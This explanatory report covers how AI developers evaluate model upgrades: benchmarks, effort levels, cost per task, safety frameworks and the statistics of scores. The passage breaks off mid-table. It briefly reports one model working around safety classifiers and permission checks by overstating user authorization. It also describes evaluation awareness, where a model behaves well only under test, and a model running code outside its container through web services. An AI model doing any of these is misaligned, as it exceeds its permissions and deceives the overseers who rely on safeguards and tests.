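# How AI developers evaluate and announce model upgrades: coding and reasoning gains, safety tests and changes in risk

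## What is a point upgrade, and what is published with one?

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to produce text, including computer code. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to these models through chat applications and interfaces for programmers. The companies replace their models often. Anthropic launched at least nine new ones between February and November 2026.

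A point upgrade is a new version of an existing model line, usually with a small change in version number, such as 5.1 to 5.2. Customers tend to notice a lower price, faster answers or better agentic coding, in which a model plans software work, edits files, runs commands and checks results over many steps without a person guiding each one. Anthropic moved its Claude Fable line from 5.1 to 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and cut the price by a fifth. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new version generates output up to 30% faster.

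An upgrade can also bring a regression, where the new version does worse than the previous one in some respect. Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's *System Card* (2026), a document of more than 200 pages released with the model.

### How a new version arises

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous number of documents, which gives it most of its general knowledge. In post-training, the developer turns the result into a usable assistant. This stage includes showing the model good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts,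 and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. Programming suits reinforcement learning well because a computer can run the code and check whether it works.

A developer can try to improve a model at any of these points. It can extend pretraining with newer text or start again from scratch. It can keep the pretrained model and add reinforcement learning on harder tasks. It can change the data, for instance by adding text that other models wrote. Or it can leave the weights unchanged and change the filters and instructions around them. These options may affect risk differently. A new pretraining run may add knowledge in every field, including biology, while a new filter changes only what users can get out of abilities the model already had.

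Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened. The training section of the Fable 5.1 card describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data, followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning." It does not include the model's size, the amount of computing power used or an explanation of what separates 5.1 from 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews these documents at length, found no meaningful differences between the next card's training section and earlier ones. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not say what any of them was.

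A few published details hint at how these models were trained. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.1, the date at which its training text ends. Fable 5 was already on sale on June 9, so the newer model almost certainly learned from newer text, but Anthropic could have either extended an old pretraining run or begun another. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available* relayed a report that GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's last model on its existing architecture and pretraining. If that is right, some earlier GPT-5 versions were made by further training a shared base model. OpenAI neither confirms nor denies this in its launch post.

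### The terms used in testing

Since the method is secret, outsiders have to judge an upgrade by its results. They usually compare models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, tests whether a model can complete difficult coding tasks to the standard of a production codebase. A benchmark becomes saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPT-6 Astra reached this point on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, with a score of 100%.

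The same weights can get quite different scores depending on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory, time limits and instructions during a task. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with a harness full of navigation aids. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch in June 2026 that the model had finished the game from raw screenshots. Scores also depend on the effort level, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before and while it acts, and therefore how much a task costs. More effort usually raises scores, but not always. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high."

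A tester also has to know which version of a model they are testing. A snapshot is a saved state of a model during training, and the one a tester sees may differ from the one customers get. Developers also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a test of knowledge about pathogens, and testers would learn nothing from the low score about what it knows. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, also complicates testing, because a model can pass by behaving well only when it notices a test.

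Safeguards are protections on a model in use, such as limits on who has access and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read the traffic and flag or block likely misuse. How strong the safeguards must be depends on the developer's safety framework. This is a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when they appear. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards.

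Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed CB-1 and judged that it had not passed CB-2. Applying either threshold takes judgment, and the company wrote that "it is difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes even the first.

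Developers publish these judgments in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model and reports its capabilities, safety tests and deployment decisions. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the severe risks from all of a developer's models together. Anthropic publishes a system card with every release but not a new risk report, so the card mostly explains how the new model changes the last report's assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of July 15, including unreleased ones. Readers therefore need both documents to follow the argument in the Fable 5.1 card.

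### From snapshot to launch, and after

Anthropic starts testing snapshots of a model well before training ends. It bases its final judgment on the release candidate (the version it intends to ship) and on the trend across the earlier snapshots.

Employees use the model before customers do. The August risk report describes a review before this internal deployment, which makes sense because a model used inside the company can already reach code and research. Internal use can also reveal behavior that a prepared test might miss. While monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

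Developers run benchmarks and safety tests in the weeks before launch. Many safety tests are automatic, but the more laborious ones need people. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defense worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 found the new model equal or worse. Participants in the human-run tests generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic called representative of the final model.

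Outside testers usually get less time and an older snapshot. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 47 days before the release. It had API access and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

When launching a model, developers usually decide who gets it and with which safeguards, rather than simply whether to release it. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. It released the model to a limited set of organizations first and to paying customers over the following days, in a form that refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks. OpenAI had also given the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol stronger safeguards and a phased release, even though it placed that model below the Critical threshold,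 reasoning that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

The developer then publishes a launch post with a table of scores, customer testimonials, a price list and the system card. Fable 5.1 came with lower costs for some users, adjusted safety interventions and new privacy protections for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that future releases could combine changes in the same way.

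These documents keep changing after launch, though most corrections are small. For example, the day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model. Other changes matter more. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first described a commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On February 10, Anthropic narrowed this to "all future frontier models," saying that the new wording matched the original promise. In June 2026, it changed the Fable 5 card's rating of alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, from "low" to "very low." The "low" rating for version 5.1 in September was therefore an increase in rated risk, which a reader with only the first version of the Fable 5 card would miss.

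A developer can also suspend access to a model after launch. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their release, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card. Anthropic later restored access to both.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic trains one model and sells it in two configurations, Fable and Mythos. Fable goes to the general public with classifiers that flag requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. An older, less capable model answers the flagged requests. Mythos goes to vetted organizations, with those safeguards relaxed for their field. At the June launch, Anthropic estimated that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the older model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

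A model can have more than two configurations. Anthropic also planned a version of Fable 5 for biologists, with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. It describes Mythos slightly differently in two parts of the 5.1 card, as having "more permissive safeguards" in one and no safeguards in the other.

Readers of test results need to know which configuration a score describes. A test of dangerous ability should use Mythos, because classifiers would hide what the weights can do, while a test of what the public can extract should use Fable. The two perform similarly on ordinary work. The table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores of 74.6% and 75.3% for the two versions on a benchmark of scientific research tasks.

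### What the version numbers measure

The table follows two lines of releases through 2026. Each interval runs from the row above.

| Developer | Release | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | April 7, 2026 | 61 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 51 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | 12 days |
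| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 45 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 39 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 69 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | about 7 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8 to 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29, 2026 | under a month |
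| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26, 2026 | 27 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 22 days |

Models came out faster than these rows show, because the rows leave out Opus 4.7, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, which were also released in the period. The July date for GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, is when it arrived in ChatGPT; a limited preview came earlier. The later OpenAI dates come mostly from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions. GPT-6 Astra must have come out in September, because its launch post cites the Fable 5.1 card of September 1 and OpenAI was comparing GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra by September 29.

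How much a version number increases is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Mythos 5 has a new whole number, yet Anthropic told customers to expect it to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos 5 "improves modestly" on cybersecurity benchmarks. For the general public, the launch was a big jump because Anthropic had previously offered that class of model only to a small group of partners. Much of the change for the public was in the safeguards that made the release possible.

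Opus 5 also got a whole number, although Anthropic introduced it in its *System Card* (2026) as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which had been out for six weeks. The step from 5.1 to 5.2 is the smallest the numbering allows, but METR called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. That verdict relies heavily on one task and on what Anthropic told the evaluators, but it describes more than a minor revision.

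At OpenAI, a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a stronger model. The company sells several models under each number, and it presented GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly matching the older GPT-6 Astra at lower cost. The Astra line seems to have skipped a number, since endoflife.date lists no GPT-6.1 Astra between the September model and GPT-6.2.

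## How are coding and reasoning gains measured before a launch?

For most scores in a launch post, a tester gives the model a set of tasks, lets it attempt each one several times, checks the results automatically and reports the average. The details of this procedure can determine how big an upgrade looks. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic measured a gain of about 1 point on a well-known coding test and 28 points on a test of scientific computing. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Fable 5 on a few tests.

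### One coding task from start to finish

FrontierCode, for example, has 150 tasks that come from real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The people who maintain those codebases wrote the tasks. One task is to fix bugs in aiohttp, an open-source Python library for web programming. The bugs are in the code that keeps a connection open so that two programs can exchange messages.

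The tester first copies the project's repository (the folder with its code and history) into a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. The container keeps the model from damaging anything outside it and lets every attempt start from the same state. The model then receives a description of the bug and works on it without help and without being told how much time it has.

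The harness now runs a loop. The model writes a command, perhaps to search the code for the function that handles incoming messages. The harness runs the command in the container and sends the output back to the model, which chooses its next command. The model might read three files, edit one, run the project's existing tests, and try again if the edit broke something. When the model finishes, the harness saves the difference between the original and edited code, called a patch.

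The grader runs the patched code against hidden tests, short programs that the model never saw. For a bug like this one, a hidden test might open a connection, send a faulty message and check that the library closes the connection properly. If the patch fails the required tests, the model fails the task. Many coding benchmarks check only whether the patch passes such tests, but FrontierCode also scores the quality of the code, partly by using another AI model as a judge. The judge checks, for example, whether the patch includes the necessary tests of its own and avoids prohibited approaches.

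A model given the same task twice will often take different steps, so a single attempt is weak evidence of its ability. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic usually averages results over five trials at the highest effort level. A model that succeeds in three of the five trials scores 60% on that task, and the benchmark score is the average across all tasks.

An average score can hide how consistent a model is. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a test of using office, shopping and research software. The model succeeded in 77.8% of trials. It solved 81.5% of the tasks at least once, but only 73.1% all three times. The last figure matters most to someone who wants to leave the model working unattended.

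### What the main coding tests add

SWE-bench is a family of tests that use real software problems. The problems in SWE-bench Pro come from actively maintained repositories and require large changes across several files, so a model has to navigate a big, unfamiliar codebase to solve them. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 problems in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds screenshots and design mockups to the problem descriptions. The best models now solve about four in five of the Pro problems, which leaves little room for a new version to score much higher.

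Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers a broader range of technical work, with 66 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands. They include computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making code run faster on graphics chips. Earlier versions of the test were very sensitive to time limits and available memory, so a model could fail because its container had too little memory. Version 4.0 has longer time limits, and more memory for a few tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science is a separate test led by researchers at Stanford. Working scientists based its 70 tasks on their own research workflows, and hidden tests check the files the model produces.

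A model's safeguards can lower its score on these tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although the two have identical weights. Comparing the Mythos 5.1 score with Fable 5's 42.0% would overstate the upgrade from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 by about 5 points.

FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark from the company Proximal, tests how long a model can keep working productively. Its 34 tasks include translating Quantum Espresso, a physics program, from the programming language Fortran into Rust, and building a graphics program that can run a flight simulator. The strongest models often work on a task for close to 20 hours. Each trial is scored between 0 and 1, with credit for partly finished work. Evaluators can therefore see whether an upgrade raised the best results or reduced the worst ones. Fable 5.1 did both. Its median task score rose from 0.41 to 0.56, and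 its share of outright failures fell from 8% to 5%.

CursorBench is closer to ordinary use. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built the test from tasks that represent how its staff and customers use the product, and it runs them in the harness its customers use. Cursor also reports the average cost per task, and Cursor itself measured the scores and costs in Anthropic's card. However, the results apply most directly to people who use Cursor.

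### Reasoning tests

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, some with images, across dozens of subjects. The questions are meant to be difficult even for specialists and impossible to answer with a quick web search. Developers often report two scores, one without tools and one with tools such as web search and code execution.

The second version is harder to run fairly, because people discuss the questions and answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to host these discussions, had Claude Opus 5 read every transcript for signs that the model had found an answer online, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Anthropic also let the model open only web addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. It had found in internal testing that a model free to construct its own addresses could use public web services to run code outside its container.

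ARC-AGI-2 requires much less knowledge. The model sees about three pairs of colored grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It then has to apply the rule to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the test, runs it on a semi-private set of puzzles, so a high score is less likely to come from having seen the answers. Leading models now score around 90%, so the test is getting close to saturation.

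Neither test is much like a software task. A model can answer a difficult physics question and still fail partway through a long programming job, so a gain in one area is weak evidence of a gain in the other.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

The table below shows the main changes Anthropic reported in September 2026. Scores are percentages, except on FrontierSWE, which is scored from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Change |
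|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80 | 81.2 | +1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0 | 55.8 | +13.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 24.7 | 52.6 | +27.9 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | +0.09 |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | 70.5 | 73.4 | +2.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.9 | 63.6 | −1.3 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.5 | 50.9 | −2.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 57.8 | 60.9 | +3.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.8 | 65.0 | +1.2 |
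| ARC-AGI-2 | 89.2 | 90.0 | +0.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.3 | 62.1 | −1.2 |

The model appears to have changed very little when judged only by SWE-bench Pro, but to have doubled in ability when judged only by Terminal-Bench-Science.

The gains differ partly because the tests left different amounts of room for improvement. Fable 5 already solved 80% of SWE-bench Pro, so a perfect successor could have gained only 20 points. The new model eliminated about 6% of Fable 5's failures on SWE-bench Pro, 24% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 37% on Terminal-Bench-Science. The gap between the tests is smaller on this measure but still large.

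A lack of room for improvement also can't explain the small gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 missed more than a third of the questions when using tools, and Fable 5.1 eliminated only about 3% of those failures. The model does seem to have improved more at some kinds of work than at others. Anthropic lists terminal-based science and engineering, computer use and long professional tasks as the areas with the largest gains. It doesn't disclose whether it trained the model specifically on this kind of work.

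On long tasks, a small improvement at each step can also produce a large improvement in the completion rate. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step must succeed and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such tasks. At 95% per step, it will finish about 36%. In real tasks a model can notice and repair a mistake, but scoring that requires it to meet every criterion has a similar effect. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the individual grading criteria, but in the same runs it met every criterion on only 19.1% of the tasks. A small change in the first figure could produce a large change in the second.

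Big jumps are also possible on Terminal-Bench-Science because any given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time on about two-thirds of the tasks. The score therefore rises mainly when tasks go from almost always failed to almost always solved. A gain of 28 points on 70 tasks is equivalent to about 20 tasks going from never solved to always solved.

Whether a new model scores higher or lower than its predecessor can depend on the test setup. On GDP.pdf, which tests how well models work with long professional documents, Fable 5.1 scored higher than its predecessor without tools (85.4% vs. 82.7%) but lower with tools (85.1% vs. 87.1%).

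Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional also fell, but only after adjustment for length. The test has 525 conversations written by physicians, and an AI judge grades the model's replies against a list of criteria. Fable 5.1's raw score rose from 68.9% to 74.2%, but the summary table in Anthropic's card gives only the length-adjusted score, which penalizes long answers. Fable 5.1 met more of the physicians' criteria but wrote so much more that the penalty outweighed the gain. OpenAI ran the same test on both Claude models with a different AI judge and found a larger length-adjusted fall, from 60.9% to 58.1%. Extra length is a real drawback for a doctor who has to read the answers between patients, but the lower score doesn't mean that the newer model has less medical knowledge.

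Anthropic's summary omits two other comparisons between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. The first is on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks that its makers wrote from scratch so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. The summary gives Fable 5.1's score, 67.4%, but not Fable 5's. OpenAI's table lists Fable 5 at 69.9%, so this is another test on which the newer model did worse. Anthropic says that some of the failed solutions were valid but more thorough than the hidden tests allowed for. The second is on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very difficult mathematics, where OpenAI's table lists both models at 87.8%.

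### Why Fable 5.1 did worse on FrontierCode

The table gives Fable 5.1's FrontierCode scores at medium effort and Fable 5's at xhigh, the second-highest of five levels. Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort and its score fell when it reasoned more, while Fable 5's score kept rising with effort, so Fable 5.1 was slightly ahead at low and medium effort and behind at high, xhigh and max.

The reason is that the test counts a change to any file outside the task as a failure, even if the change is correct and useful, because Cognition wanted patches that a maintainer could accept without editing them. At higher effort, Fable 5.1 more often added a comment in a neighboring file, edited a page of documentation or created a new automated check when it could have reused an existing one. Its results on the criteria for correct code continued to improve.

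Whether this is a regression depends on the user. On a large project, someone has to review every changed line, and unrequested edits waste their time and can introduce bugs. A person working alone might welcome the extra documentation. A benchmark that ran only hidden tests would have missed the change in behavior.

Users can partly correct the problem. Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief and skip unnecessary comments and documentation reduced the out-of-scope edits. But it reported the scores without that instruction because it wanted to keep to the official version of the test.

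In its test of GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI told the model to avoid unrelated cleanup, follow the project's conventions and aim for clean code that a maintainer could merge. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote, adding that the message resembles one the model receives in Codex, its coding product, and that it had not optimized the wording for the test. This is a reasonable way to measure what Codex users will get, but Astra's 64.5% on the Extended set is not directly comparable to Fable 5.1's 63.6%, because only Astra had instructions that address the exact behavior for which Fable 5.1 lost points.

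Fable 5.1 cost about half as much per task as Fable 5 at low, medium and high effort, and about 30% less at xhigh and max. In Anthropic's headline comparison, which sets Fable 5.1 at medium effort against Fable 5 at xhigh, the new model scored 1.3 points lower on the Extended set at less than half the cost. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic says the model matches or exceeds Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. On FrontierCode, this is true at low and medium effort but not at the higher levels.

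### Why a score needs its effort level and price

Developers increasingly plot a model's score against its cost per task, with one point for each effort level, so each model appears as a curve. An upgrade can raise the curve, giving users better results for the same money, or shift it toward lower costs, giving them the same results for less.

On CursorBench, Fable 5.1 at max effort scored 2.9 points higher than Fable 5 and cost a little over half as much. At medium effort it scored 68.0% for $3.53 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% for $5.69 per task at its max setting. A table of only the top scores would show the modest gain but not the lower cost, which many customers would probably care about more.

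Developers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word, so a task's cost depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes as well as on the price per token. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had the same list price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so most of the saving on FrontierCode and CursorBench presumably came from Fable 5.1 using fewer tokens. Cheaper rates for text the system had already stored could also have contributed.

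A price cut doesn't necessarily make a model cheap to use. Fable 5.2's list price is 20% lower, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranked it the most expensive of 73 models, at $26.54 per task. The independent testing company ran it at max effort on nine benchmarks, and it came first of 74 models on the combined score. It took 44 minutes on a typical task, compared with a median of 13 minutes for similarly priced models, and wrote 275 million tokens across all the tests, almost four times the median. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), from the French trade press, similarly considered the model worthwhile only at high effort, where it is very expensive, and less efficient at medium and low.

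Raising effort from the second-highest setting to the highest often improves a model's score very little. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Fable 5.1 rated 1694 at max effort and 1686 at xhigh, a difference too small to be meaningful, and the xhigh runs used 19% fewer tokens. At high effort the rating fell to 1611, but the model used 47% fewer tokens and still beat every non-Claude model on the test. Most customers would have little reason to pay for max effort, even though the headline score comes from that setting.

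An upgrade can be cheaper at one effort level and more expensive at another. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Simon Willison (2026) asked several OpenAI models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and recorded what each drawing cost. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra's drawing cost 18 cents and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 cents. At max effort, the older model's drawing cost 63 cents and the newer one's 89 cents. OpenAI had cut the price per token by a fifth, so the newer model must have written far more at that setting. This was a single prompt, so the exact amounts could easily vary, but it's enough to show that a claim that a model is cheaper should specify the effort level.

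Developers can also pay for more computation to get results faster. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program's source code from only the finished program and its documentation. A team of five copies reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single copy needed, but used more tokens. The weights were the same in both cases, so comparing a team's score with an older model's solo score doesn't show that the model itself improved.

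### How other upgrades compare

OpenAI's upgrade from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was a bigger step than Anthropic's from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and OpenAI chose the version number to reflect that. The gains were as uneven as those in Anthropic's upgrade.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | +1.4 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5 | 53.3 | +5.8 |
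| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 | +20.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 22.4 | 64.6 | +42.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0 | 97.6 | +14.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5 | 95.0 | +2.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8 | 99.9 | +92.1 |

The two terminal tests again show large gains, while an established type of coding test shows almost none. The most extreme contrast is between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, two tests from the same foundation. ARC-AGI-2 had little room left for improvement. ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them, and the score rose from near the bottom of the scale to the top with Astra. OpenAI changed two settings in the harness for Astra's run. It says the changes bring the test closer to real use and do not target ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't give a score for Astra without them.

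OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level, while Anthropic usually reports the score at the highest level. For most models and tests the results will be about the same, but when a model gets worse beyond medium effort, as Fable 5.1 does on FrontierCode, OpenAI's rule gives a higher score.

This affects the comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. On the product page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports that scores on FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version of the test, rose from 32.4% to 49.1% at xhigh effort. If Fable 5.1 also does best at medium effort on the new version, 32.4% understates its ability and the real gain is smaller than 17 points. Fable 5.2 also improved substantially on tests without this problem, from 56.3% to 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, from 52.6% to 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and from 65.6% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. By these measures, the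 gain from 5.1 to 5.2 was larger than the gain from 5 to 5.1 on long software projects and difficult questions, and somewhat smaller on scientific computing.

Google's scores in the OpenAI and Anthropic tables show the risk of relying on a single coding test. In OpenAI's table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8% on DeepSWE, almost level with GPT-6 Astra and well ahead of Fable 5.1, but it scores 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a third of Astra's result. In Anthropic's table, the newer Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, but trails it by 10 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic lists Gemini's FrontierCode score at medium effort and its own models' scores at xhigh, so that row is hard to interpret without knowing what each setting cost.

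Neither table includes an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Customers who want to compare a free model with the newest paid ones need another source, such as Artificial Analysis, which tests both.

OpenAI focused the announcement of its most recent upgrade on cost. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that both models deliver better results with fewer output tokens. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The cheaper Sol model came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. Reporting cost alongside scores tells customers more than scores alone, although they still need to know which effort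 levels OpenAI compared.

Interpreting a reported gain also requires knowing the starting score. OpenAI reported a 9-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science and called the result a new high. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed that model at 64.6%, which would put the new one at about 74%, just below Fable 5.2. Only the 68.1% listed for GPT-6 Astra in Anthropic's later table is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since it would put the new model in first place at about 77%.

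OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. It noted that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which an older fallback model was used. Both models have list prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, and Anthropic charges less than OpenAI for stored input. If the 5% figure is right, almost all of the twentyfold difference in cost comes from how much text each model processed to do the same work.

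## When is a higher score a real gain?

A model's score varies from one run to the next, so a new version can score higher by luck. It can also score higher because the tester gave it more memory, it found the answers online, or the hidden tests happened to suit its usual approach. Several of the gains developers reported in 2026 are small enough that any one of these factors could explain them.

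### How big a gap can luck produce?

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems, and collected 60,000 attempts. A model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation.

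Statisticians express this uncertainty as a standard error (SE). If a model passes a share p of n independent attempts, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it will contain the model's true pass rate about 95% of the time. For the gap between models A and B, the two errors combine as

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3%, each over 990 trials. Fable 5.1's standard error is √(0.558 × 0.442 / 990), or about 1.6 points, and Opus 5's is about the same. The 3.5-point gap between them has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 7.9. That interval includes zero, so the two models could be equally good at this kind of work. Fable 5.1's 13.8-point lead over Fable 5 is more than six standard errors, which is far too large to be noise.

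The 1.2-point gain on SWE-bench Pro doesn't pass this check. If Anthropic ran each of the 731 public tasks five times, the interval is about −0.6 to 3.0, which includes zero.

### Why 990 trials count for less than they seem to

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but the 990 trials were 15 attempts at each of 66 tasks, and a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. Fifteen successes on one task are weak evidence of how the model would do on other tasks.

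*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard method for calculating the uncertainty in a benchmark score. It treats the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from all the similar tasks that could have been in it. Repeated attempts at one task form a cluster, and counting each attempt separately makes the score look too precise. To avoid this, evaluators can average the attempts at each task, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages, with n as the number of tasks. Questions can also form clusters when they share a source text. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

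Calculating the clustered error requires a result for each task, and Anthropic's card gives only averages for Terminal-Bench 4.0. A rough estimate is possible using one of Miller's examples, which assumes that a model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Under that assumption, with 66 tasks and 15 attempts at each, a model's error would be about 3.8 points instead of 1.6.

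Part of this uncertainty cancels out when both models attempt the same tasks. Suppose an old version solves three tasks 10%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a new version solves them 20%, 60% and 90% of the time. The pass rates differ widely between tasks, but the gain is 10 percentage points on each. A paired comparison calculates the gap on each task and computes the standard error from the spread of those gaps. This shrinks the standard error most when the models' pass rates are highly correlated, meaning that both tend to do worse on the same tasks.

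The table applies each method to the two gaps. Every row except the first uses Miller's even spread of difficulty, so those rows are illustrations rather than measurements.

| Method | Lead over Opus 5 (3.5 points) | Lead over Fable 5 (13.8 points) |
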